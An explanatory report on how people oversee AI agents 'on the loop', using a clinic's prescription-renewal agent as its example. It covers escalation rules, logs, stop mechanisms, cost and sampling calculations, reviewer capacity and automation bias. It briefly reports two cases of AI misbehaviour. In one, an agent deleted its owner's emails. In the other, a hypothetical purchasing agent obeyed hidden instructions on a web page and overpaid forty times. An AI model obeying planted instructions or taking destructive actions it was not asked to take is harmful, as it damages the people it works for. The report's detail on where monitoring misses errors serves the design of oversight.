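# Human-on-the-Loop Oversight of AI in Patient Care and Legal Compliance

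## What does it mean for a person to be in, on or out of the loop?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system does and can stop it or change the result. Engineers, lawyers and clinicians classify oversight by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A person can be in, on or out of the loop, depending on who acts first and what the person can still change.

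Suppose a patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years asks a clinic for another three months' supply. An AI system reads the patient's record, finds the latest blood pressure and kidney results, checks for newer drugs that might interact with the tablet, and prepares a renewal. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) mentions a programme in Utah that already lets AI models refill prescriptions. The clinic can run such a system in three ways.

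When a doctor is in the loop, a prescription renewal waits in a queue until the doctor approves it. Before then, the doctor can change the dose, ask for a blood test or refuse the renewal. If the doctor is away and nobody covers, the patient gets no tablets.

With a doctor on the loop, the system sends the renewal to the pharmacy at once. The doctor reviews it that evening, or reviews a sample of the week's renewals. The doctor also reviews any "escalations", which are requests that the system passed to a person because they met a set condition. The doctor can change more if the review happens sooner. If the patient has not collected the prescription, the doctor can cancel it by phone. If the patient has been taking the tablets for four days, the doctor can stop the treatment but cannot undo the doses already taken. The intervention window is the time between the system's action and the last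 moment at which anyone can prevent its harm.

When everyone is out of the loop, the system sends the renewal and no person approves or routinely monitors individual prescriptions. The clinic can still change the system's rules or switch it off, perhaps after a complaint, but nobody is in a position to catch this patient's wrong renewal.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish these arrangements by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person was in the loop and worked as a "gate". If it would, but the person could have prevented or altered the result, the person was on the loop and worked as a "switch". They apply this test to an influential scale of automation levels from 2000. At level 5, the computer acts only if a human approves; at level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.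 Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between these two levels. A clinical example supports their view, since a doctor who falls asleep will hold up a prescription renewal that needs approval but not one that goes out unless vetoed.

Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the workflow, regardless of how carefully anyone works. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every renewal without reading it is still in the loop.

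### From control rooms to ethics guidelines

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the word "loop" may come from control theory, where it means a continuous cycle in which a system measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a target, as a thermostat does. In the 1940s, engineers treated people as part of this cycle. They described the human operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations that they used for machines, according to *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020). The operator read the machine's state by eye and corrected it by hand.

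With a computer and its own sensors and motors, a machine could close the loop by itself, at least for short periods, while the operator set its goals, watched it work and took over when necessary. Sheridan calls this "supervisory control" and compares the operator to someone supervising a human subordinate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed an early application, undersea work, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the last of the six stages that Sheridan describes, one person supervises several such machines at once, which is the main economic attraction of on-the-loop oversight today.

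The labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both while supervised by an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The US Air Force had already predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The vocabulary was never uniform even in this field. The Pentagon's 2012 directive used the term "semi-autonomous" for related weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

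Human Rights Watch's 2012 report counted a weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its label, if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The report quotes Peter Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, on the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. He says its operator has about half a second to override it, and few are willing to. A doctor with ten minutes to review 400 renewals would be in much the same position, on the loop in name but effectively out of it.

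Machine learning added another meaning, in which the people in the loop provide labels and corrections that a model learns from. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the ordinary user of an AI system now has all these roles, and must prevent accidents (as in aviation), authorise serious actions (as with weapons) and, often without noticing, produce training data.

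The terms entered European policy with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The guidelines list in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight and add "human-in-command", which concerns the larger decisions about a system: whether to use it, for what, and under whose rules. The phrase was already in use. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU, had adopted an opinion on the effects of AI on society, and its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained in the EESC press notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used". A clinic's board exercises command in this sense when it decides that software may renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets but not opioids, even though the board never sees the individual prescriptions.

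### Definitions that do not agree

Any two documents on this subject will probably define its terms differently. Baum and Laux call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous".

The European expert group defined on-the-loop oversight as the ability of a human to intervene during a system's design cycle and monitor its operation (reproduced on the guidelines web page *Human Agency and Oversight*). Under that definition, an engineer who sets the maximum dose before launch is on the loop, even if the engineer never looks at a renewal. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" oversight and count it as on-the-loop only if the person can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. They distinguish it from "synchronous" oversight, where a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, and "asynchronous" oversight, where a person later reviews logs or audits and corrects the system's future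 behaviour.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines the terms partly by level of risk. On-the-loop means human supervision of low-risk systems, while in-the-loop is reserved for medium and high risk. In the paper's example from clinical trials, software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags reports whose seriousness or cause is in doubt. This may well be sound advice, but it is unhelpful as a definition because evidence, not the wording of a term, should determine whether supervision is safe enough for a riskier task.

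A sharper conflict in usage comes from software engineering. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which AI makes most routine decisions and people step in selectively, and "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a human keeps the final decision. A hospital that bought a "human-in-the-loop" product of this kind, expecting a doctor to approve every order, would get a system that decided most routine orders itself.

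Poursoltan and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and its health system, define "on the loop" for clinical use. The AI tool starts an action without prior human review, and staff oversee it asynchronously. The tool escalates cases that meet preset criteria of uncertainty or exception, and staff may review selected actions shortly after they occur. From here on, "on the loop" has this meaning. An outsider can check whether anyone reviewed an action before it happened, and the definition doesn't specify how risky the task is or how well the supervision works. It also fits the way clinics and offices run, since few of them can pay someone to watch a screen all day. The same pattern occurs in education. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month study of tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on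 its answers.

Baum and Laux would class the evening check of an uncollected prescription as synchronous, because the doctor can still stop it, and the check of tablets already swallowed as asynchronous. The drawback of Poursoltan and colleagues' definition is that it puts both under one heading, so the length of the intervention window has to be established separately for each task. They are aware of this, since one of their evaluation questions for predictive tools on the loop is whether staff detect errors while they can still correct them.

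### Four ways to deploy the same system

Poursoltan and colleagues place on-the-loop oversight among four configurations, each of which yields different evidence about whether the system works.

| Configuration | What the AI output does | What staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Goes into a log and affects no one's care | Compare it with what later happened to patients | A sepsis risk model runs unseen beside normal care |
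| In the loop | Waits for a staff member | Review it and decide whether and how to use it | A clinician edits a drafted reply to a patient's message |
| On the loop | Starts an action at once | Take escalated cases and review selected actions afterwards | A risk model starts outreach to patients, and staff check flagged or sampled cases |
| Automated | Starts actions at scale, with established escalation rules | Resolve escalated cases and monitor outcomes and safety | Software extracts routine data from patient charts |

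Silent deployment can show whether a model's predictions are accurate for a hospital's own patients, but not whether acting on them helps anyone. When staff work in the loop, every edit, override and rejection they make provides evidence. A hospital that moves to on-the-loop operation loses most of this evidence and has to replace it with deliberate audits and checks on whether the system escalates the right cases. The automated configuration comes closest to "out of the loop", though people still resolve the cases that the software escalates. Poursoltan and colleagues want a health system to settle the escalation criteria before it automates, possibly during an earlier on-the-loop period.

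Poursoltan and colleagues argue that the configurations in the table need not follow one another, that more automation is not inherently the preferred endpoint, and that for many uses a person in the loop may permanently remain the right arrangement. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), however, reports interviews with practitioners in other industries, many of whom anticipated a move to on-the-loop oversight. Almost all regarded in-the-loop control as the present default. One, from the energy industry, described building confidence in a system and then incrementally releasing the human. Another, in defence surveillance, described a fixed limit, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however capable the technology becomes. These expectations are not evidence that a hospital would be safer with an arrangement at the bottom of the table than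 with one in the middle.

### AI agents and the cost of approving every step

The pressure to move people out of the loop comes largely from AI agents. Research on software agents predates today's language models. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, describe the agents in that research as goal-oriented, autonomous entities that perceive their surroundings, act on them and communicate with one another. Current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A chatbot produces one answer to one request, but an agent, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, carries out many steps without anyone programming each one and uses tools such as databases, payment systems or e-mail.

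The prescription system is an agent if it plans its own steps. In this example it takes six: it opens the record, requests a missing test result, consults an interaction database, writes to the pharmacy, messages the patient and files a note. Suppose a clinic receives 200 requests a day and a doctor needs 30 seconds to approve each step. Approving every step would take ten hours a day, much of it spent on routine actions such as opening a file. Approving each renewal once, at the end, would take an hour and forty minutes.

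Methnani and colleagues note that requiring human input at every step creates bottlenecks, and that the person may not know enough at a given step to influence it usefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a user can meaningfully review them, and how users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise states that too many requests, or requests made under time pressure, reduce the benefit of delegating the work and can make the review worse.

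*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis that draws on policing, goes further. Organisations want both the time that automation saves and careful human judgement on the same work. The analysis calls this combination incoherent for general-purpose AI, because careful review takes the time and expertise that the software was supposed to free. That is too strong for a case like the renewal, where checking a prepared prescription against three test results takes less time than assembling it, so a clinic can keep a doctor in the loop and still save some work. The argument is stronger where checking means redoing the task, as when a lawyer must reread a thousand documents to know whether a summary of them is right.

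Baum and Laux warn that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop changes the mental demands of the job without reducing them, because the supervisor must stay alert to a process they no longer take part in.

An organisation rarely has to choose one arrangement for a whole agent, because each kind of decision can have its own. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. *Agent-Native Applications* describes checkpoints that designers set in advance for particular actions, and reviews that the coordinating software requests during a run when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. A clinic could let its renewal agent read records and consult databases freely, have a doctor review unchanged renewals the same evening, and require approval before the agent changes a dose.

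## How does on-the-loop supervision work, and how many errors can it catch?

A clinic that lets its renewal agent act first does most of its supervising in advance. It decides which renewals the agent may send, which ones the agent must pass to a person and what record the agent keeps, and these decisions determine which errors a doctor will see on the evening list.

The share of errors that doctors catch depends heavily on the escalation conditions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the conditions flag 60% of the agent's wrong renewals, doctors review a random 10% of the rest, and they notice the mistake in 70% of the wrong renewals they review. Doctors then catch 42% of all errors through escalation and a little under 3% through the random sample, and miss the other 55%. Doubling the sample would catch fewer than three more errors in every hundred, while escalation conditions that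 flagged 70% of errors would catch about six more.

### Setting up supervision, step by step

The clinic starts by listing what the agent may do. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents as they run, divides the limits on an agent into three classes. A hard constraint blocks an action. A soft constraint lets it through but records it or slows the agent down. An escalation constraint holds the action until a person decides.

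The clinic might set a hard constraint against opioids. The constraint is weakest as an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the model may misread or ignore it. Besanson writes that a legal prohibition found only in the prompt is "not a constraint; it is an aspiration". A pharmacy connection that refuses opioid orders is much stronger, since the agent cannot override it.

Escalation conditions then specify which actions need a person's decision. In Besanson's example, a company's purchasing agent must hold any order of €50,000 or more for a manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. If the manager does not answer in time, the system refuses the order. This condition is easy to write because the software only has to check the type of action and the amount. Clinical escalation conditions are harder to write because the software often misjudges the cases that most need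 a doctor. Poursoltan and colleagues mention one partial remedy, predictive models that return "I don't know" when a patient differs too much from those in the training data.

An escalated renewal waits for a doctor, so the doctor is in the loop for that case. Any supervised system with escalation conditions therefore includes some prior approval, and the clinic chooses how much. Loose conditions let errors through, while strict ones send doctors so many harmless cases that they stop reading carefully. So Besanson wants the designer to set the conditions and the staffing together.

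The system must also keep a log that lets someone else work out what happened. Besanson's records include the information the agent had, what it did, what changed as a result, which constraints the software checked and on whose authority the agent acted. For a renewal, the log needs the kidney result as it stood when the agent read it. Otherwise the evening reviewer may see a newer result and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it, or excuse the agent's decision for the wrong reason.

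Logs become harder to use when several agents share a task, because each agent's log covers only its own part. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests a test in which reviewers reconstruct what happened in completed cases and identify where someone could have intervened. The test measures how accurate the reviewers are and how long they take.

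Live alerts operate while the agent is working. A monitor wrapped around an action can interrupt it, for instance when its cost passes a limit. A check that runs just after an action can only block the next one. In a clinic, alerts are probably better at spotting patterns than single mistakes. Software can easily detect that renewals of one drug have tripled since noon, but one patient's wrong renewal gives no such signal because it looks like the correct ones.

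In retrospective review, a person checks the agent's finished work. This can protect the patient whose case is reviewed, and it can also show the clinic how often the agent errs, provided the reviewer is right. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. Human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the human reviewers. A clinic that counted every disagreement as a model error would have considerably overestimated the models' error rate, so a second reviewer needs to check disagreements.

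When a reviewer finds an error, the doctor cancels or changes the prescription, and the clinic looks for other patients affected by the same fault. If the agent misread one laboratory's units, every patient tested by that laboratory may be affected. Poursoltan and colleagues list time to correction among the things to measure and suggest that a health system respond to poor results by revising its escalation conditions, auditing more often or narrowing what the software may do.

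Finally, someone must be able to stop the system. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to halt an agent, withdraw its access to tools, pause a workflow, reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect, and switch the work to manual. If the agent has started other agents, the stop signal has to reach them too, and each needs a time limit so that any the signal misses will still shut down. Watching the system is not enough, as shown by an incident they mention in which the director of alignment at Meta watched her own AI agent delete all her emails.

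A clinic also needs a way to keep working after it stops the agent. If no one on staff remembers how to process a renewal by hand, the doctor with the authority to stop the agent will hesitate to do so. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people, partly to preserve this skill.

### A design for simplified texts

Few published designs set out these steps in detail. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) does so for software that rewrites difficult documents for older people, people with intellectual disabilities and other readers who struggle with official prose. People guide the language model while it drafts. Software then scores the draft and applies if-then rules to decide whether an expert should review it.

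One rule sends a draft to an expert if it scores above 80 for readability but below 0.85 on a measure of how closely its meaning matches the original. Such scores suggest that the draft reads easily because the model has lost some of the content. Another rule flags drafts from which the model has deleted essential material. The cut-offs can differ between groups of readers, and some evidence suggests they should. In an earlier study with 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities, the older adults rejected every synonym offered in 16.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the other group.

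Moreno and Martínez illustrate the process with a notice about hunting and fishing licences in Madrid. The model replaced *trámites* (administrative procedures) with *papeleos* (roughly "paperwork"), which is easier to understand but less precise and too colloquial for an official notice. The framework routes the sentence to an expert, and the approved version reads *trámites administrativos*.

The expert works from a checklist with six headings, and a text complies if it satisfies at least two-thirds of them. This is too lenient for some documents, because a text could comply while failing the relevance heading, which includes preserving the essentials. That may be tolerable in a notice about fishing, but a hospital discharge summary that fails this heading could omit an instruction to stop taking a drug.

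The framework disables automatic approval in high-risk areas, such as drug dosages in a discharge summary and legal warnings in a contract. Elsewhere, experts sample 5–10% of outputs even when the software has approved them automatically, and they must review outputs after any new release of the model or the policies. Moreno and Martínez call all expert review after drafting "on the loop". By the definition used here, though, an expert who must approve a dosage before the patient sees the text is in the loop.

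The framework comes with a worked example but no trial of the whole process. The 5–10% figure is a design choice, and Moreno and Martínez don't report how many errors it catches.

### When does supervision cost less than approval?

A simple calculation can help decide whether people should approve actions in advance or supervise them. The rule below compares average costs per action for routine actions that meet no escalation condition. Its inputs are invented for illustration.

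| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of actions that are wrong | 0.002, or one in 500 |
| H | Average harm from a wrong action | $50,000 or $2,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $10 |
| W | Cost of making one action wait for approval | $5 |
| s | Share of actions reviewed afterwards | 0.1 |
| d_in | Share of errors that a person notices when approving | 0.7 |
| d_on | Share of errors that a person notices when reviewing afterwards | 0.7 |
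| r | Share of the harm still preventable at that review | 0.5 |

Approving every action first costs c + W, plus the harm from errors that the approver misses, which is pH(1 − d_in). Supervising costs sc for the reviews, plus the harm that they fail to prevent, pH(1 − s·d_on·r). A later review prevents harm only if someone selects the case, notices the error and still has time to act, so the calculation multiplies these three factors together. Supervision is cheaper when

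pH(d_in − s·d_on·r) < (1 − s)c + W.

On the left is the extra harm that supervision allows. On the right is the money and delay that it saves.

If an average error does $50,000 of harm, the left side is $66.50 and the right side is $14, so the clinic should approve first. If it does $2,000 of harm, the left side falls to $2.66 and the right side stays at $14, so the clinic should supervise. The two methods cost the same when an average error does about $10,500 of harm.

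On the same figures, a 10% sample prevents very little harm directly. Each additional review costs $10 and, at a harm of $2,000, prevents $1.40 of harm on average. The clinic may still have good reason to review a sample, to find out how often the agent errs. At a harm of $50,000, each later review prevents $35 of harm on average, so a clinic that insisted on supervising actions afterward should review all of them. Reviews and remaining harm would then cost $75 per action, compared with $45 for approving actions first.

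### The intervention window

The value of r depends on how much of the intervention window remains at the time of review. It is close to 1 while the tablets are still at the pharmacy, and it falls with each dose the patient takes. The table shows the average harm per error below which supervision is cheaper, with the other inputs held fixed.

| Share reviewed afterwards | No harm preventable (r = 0) | Half (r = 0.5) | 90% (r = 0.9) | All (r = 1) |
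|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $10,500 | $11,000 | $11,100 |
| 50% | $7,100 | $9,500 | $13,000 | $14,300 |
| 100% | $3,600 | $7,100 | $35,700 | No limit |

Reversibility hardly matters in the top row, because doctors never look at nine renewals in ten. It matters a great deal in the bottom row, where they review every renewal. If they do so while all the harm is still preventable, supervision achieves everything that approval does and avoids the wait. But if the reviews come too late to help anyone, the clinic pays for them without preventing any harm.

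The claim that a decision can always be reversed is therefore a weak argument for supervision unless someone also reviews most cases in time. Even if every case is reviewed, when the average harm is $50,000, r must be above about 0.93 before supervision becomes cheaper.

A clinic can raise r by reviewing sooner. It can also lengthen the window by having the agent prepare renewals at once but release them to the pharmacy the next morning, though this brings back some of the delay. Neither helps with some actions, such as e-mailing a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address, because the clinic cannot undo the disclosure.

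### What the cost rule leaves out

The average harm per error can be misleading when harms are very unequal. Suppose 999 wrong renewals in 1,000 do no damage and one costs $2 million. The average is $2,000, so the rule favours supervision, but few clinics would want to rely on a 10% sample to find the $2 million error. It is better to divide the work into classes and apply the rule to each, with an approval gate for any class that might contain a catastrophic error. Moreno and Martínez's framework, for example, bans automatic approval of dosages.

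The rule also treats each error as a separate event, but software tends to repeat its errors. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical AI purchasing agent at a manufacturer. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

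Darapaneni and colleagues build this repetition into a cost model. If a is the share of actions taken without review, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything if h exceeds c and nothing if h is less than c. When errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. With β at 1.5 and h at about 30% of c, the cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed. If h rises to 80% of c, that share falls to 8%.

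Unlike the rule above, this model fails to penalize errors that a reviewer looks at and misses. Darapaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. Their qualitative point is still sound. If errors repeat, the harm depends on how many actions occur between reviews, so a clinic should shorten that interval before it enlarges the sample.

The rule leaves out two more things, so any answer it produces calls for caution. It fixes the detection rates at 70%, but a tired doctor with a long list may notice far fewer errors, whether approving or reviewing. It also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. The clinic saves the $14, while the harm falls mostly on patients, who had no say in the choice.

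### What a sample can reveal

A doctor who reviews 250 renewals and finds no errors has not shown that the agent makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is 1.2% for 250 renewals. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. The formula works for samples of more than 30.

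With 250 error-free reviews, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. With 1,250, the limit falls to about 0.24%. Confirming the one-in-500 rate in the cost example would take 1,500 error-free reviews, or $15,000 at $10 each. An agent that errs once in 500 renewals has a 61% chance of making no errors in 250 reviews, but only about an 8% chance of making none in 1,250.

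These limits apply only to errors that reviewers would notice. If doctors notice 70% of the errors they look at, the limits rise to about 1.7% and 0.34%. Reid and colleagues recommend that a clinic estimate its own doctors' rate by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the doctors catch. They also recommend having reviewers re-examine some past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what the reviewers caught under normal load.

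How tight the limit is depends on the number of cases reviewed and very little on the percentage. A clinic with 200 renewals a day that samples 5% of them reviews ten a day and reaches 250 in 25 working days. At the same rate, a clinic with 20 renewals a day would need 250 working days. By then the supplier may well have replaced the model, and the old reviews would be poor evidence about the new one. This is a good reason for Moreno and Martínez's rule that review is mandatory after each release.

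The formula can mislead someone who is comparing systems. If one supplier's software has passed 250 reviews and another's has passed 1,250, their limits of 1.2% and 0.24% differ because the second has been checked more, which does not show that it is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism, and adds that the formula's pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several limits. A clinic that added up the limits for six steps in a renewal would exaggerate the total risk.

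Random sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors. Suppose 10,000 actions contain ten errors. A 5% sample misses all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample misses them all about 35% of the time. The clinic would have to sample about 26% of the actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. Reviewers may also miss errors that are in the sample. If they notice 70% of them, the chance of finding none rises to 70% for the 5% sample and 48% for the 10% sample.

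Repeated errors are much easier to find. A random 5% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the purchasing agent's forty bad orders. The company in the example lost money because nobody checked the orders until the end of the month. Checking 5% of them each day would probably have exposed the fault well before the fortieth bad order.

Darapaneni and colleagues give a related example from auditing, in which an auditor checks eight of a company's twenty controls each year and recognises a faulty control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. Repeated audits are therefore useful when a fault persists and does little damage in the meantime, but a patient on the wrong dose needs the error caught before a third audit.

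They recommend sampling more heavily from cases where errors are likely. Suppose software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 actions as higher risk, perhaps because the patient has poor kidney function, and those 1,000 contain six of the ten errors. A clinic that can review 500 actions might check 400 from the marked group and 100 of the others at random. Its sample would include about 2.4 errors on average, compared with 0.5 for a random sample of the same size. The chance of missing all ten errors would fall from 60% to under 5%.

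Targeted review leaves the clinic knowing little about the remaining cases. If the 100 ordinary cases it reviews contain no errors, the error rate among all 9,000 ordinary actions is probably below 3%, which still allows up to 270 errors. The clinic must also weight the two groups by size when it estimates the overall error rate, or the agent will look about five times worse than it is. The risk marker may also be wrong. If most errors occur among patients the software considers safe, a purely targeted review will find few errors among the difficult patients and miss most of the agent's mistakes. A clinic should therefore keep some random reviews, even though they catch few errors.

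### How much can one supervisor handle?

Robotics researchers have studied a similar staffing problem, namely how many robots one person can look after. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as the expected time that a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the expected time that the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The maximum number of robots, called the fan-out, is

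neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If three interactions fit into one neglect period, the operator can manage three robots besides the original, or four in total. Similarly, suppose AI agents telephone patients after they leave hospital, and each agent needs five minutes of a nurse's attention after every 30 minutes of working alone. The formula gives a limit of seven agents per nurse.

The limit of seven agents assumes that the nurse responds instantly. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied operators who each supervised four simulated drones, and added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that it needs help. If each telephone agent waits five minutes on average, the nurse's limit falls from seven agents to four.

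Including waiting time cut Cummings and Mitchell's predictions of operator capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of the time operators took to notice a problem. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% in their closest case to on-the-loop oversight, a highly automated system in which operators managed by exception. They present even the corrected figure as an upper limit. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) also finds the older fan-out models too optimistic, because their variables mix the robot's abilities with the operator's behaviour.

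In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich also point out a problem with the "plus one robot" way of thinking. Each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They also show that neglect time can be a poor goal in itself, since a designer can increase it simply by making the robot slower.

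The fan-out formula doesn't fit a clinic perfectly. A neglected robot often slows down or stops, which an attentive operator can see, but a renewal agent that starts making mistakes keeps working at the same speed. For such an agent, a sensible neglect time is the time until an unreviewed error becomes irreversible, whether or not anything appears to be wrong.

A clinic can directly estimate the workload from sampling and escalation. Suppose the agent handles 200 renewals a day and escalates 40 of them. The doctor spends five minutes on each escalated case and samples 10% of the remaining 160 at three minutes each. That takes just over four hours, compared with the hour and forty minutes needed to approve every renewal in the earlier example. Supervision takes longer here because the doctor spends more time on each difficult case. This may be a much better use of the time, but a clinic can't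 assume supervision will save work.

Daily totals also don't show the queue that forms because escalated cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Besanson models this queue with a standard queueing formula. The table applies the formula to one doctor who handles an average of 12 cases an hour, and adds the chance that a case waits more than an hour before the doctor opens it.

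| Escalated cases per hour | Share of doctor's time in use | Average wait | Chance of waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 4% |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes | 27% |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 52% |

When 12 cases arrive an hour, the doctor has exactly enough time on average to review them, but the expected wait grows without limit because idle time in quiet spells can't be used for cases that arrive later. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A clinic that plans to keep its doctor fully occupied should therefore expect answers to be both slow and poor.

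Besanson compares the average wait with the intervention window and calls escalation ineffective if the wait is longer. This comparison is necessary, but many cases can be late even when the average wait is within the window. With a one-hour window and 10.8 cases an hour, the average wait is 45 minutes, but more than a quarter of cases wait longer than an hour. The clinic should instead set a limit on the share of late cases.

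An on-the-loop system also needs a rule for cases that no doctor reaches in time. Besanson requires the system to refuse the action, because automatic approval would remove the safeguard when it is under most strain. This is right for a purchase order but less clearly right for medicines, since a refused renewal can leave a patient without tablets. A clinic might instead authorise a few days' supply while the case waits, if that is reasonably safe for the drug involved.

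If cases keep arriving faster than the doctor can review them, the backlog grows each day. When nine hours of cases arrive in each eight-hour day, ten hours of cases are unread after ten days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping how much work enters a review queue, on the grounds that a bounded workload keeps review substantive. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and monitoring how long cases have been waiting, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors caught. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

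*Queue & AI* (2026) states that an AI system can relieve an overloaded clinic only if it reduces the average human attention per task, including the work that its failures create, by enough to bring the total below capacity. Suppose a doctor has 480 minutes a day for 200 renewals that take three minutes each by hand, or 600 minutes in total. If renewals through the agent take one minute of attention on average, sending 30% of them through the agent matches demand to capacity, and the clinic must send more than that to keep the queue under control. If escalations, sampling and corrections raise the average to two and a half minutes, the queue will keep growing even if the clinic sends all 200 renewals through the agent, because they will still take 500 minutes.

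## How well do people notice the errors of an AI system they supervise?

The 70% detection rate in the cost example was a guess. In experiments and reviews of clinical work, people catch from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths of errors, depending on the task and on what the reviewer already knows about the case.

Supervisors miss errors in two different ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a doctor reads a prescription renewal for a patient with failing kidneys and approves it because the agent proposed it. A vigilance decrement is a loss of attention during a long watch in which little happens, as when a nurse overlooks an important alert after watching a quiet dashboard for hours.

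Automation bias is the bigger threat to in-the-loop control, because the supervisor sees the machine's answer with every case. Approval fatigue, the inattention caused by repeated permission requests, makes it worse. The vigilance decrement is the bigger threat to live on-the-loop monitoring, where the supervisor has nothing to do until something goes wrong. A doctor who reviews a sample each evening faces both automation bias and the vigilance decrement, because they see the agent's answers and rarely meet an error. If the agent errs once in 500 renewals, a doctor who reviews 20 each working day will meet a real error about once in five weeks.

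In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline. The system takes over the routine work that kept the operator in practice and leaves the rare cases it cannot handle, so the operator is least prepared when someone most needs to intervene. Aviation had this problem early. Ong, Merle and colleagues write in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that automation made flying safer but sometimes led to misplaced trust in complex systems.

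### An AI system that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI system starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system.

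The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people think before the recommendation can influence them.

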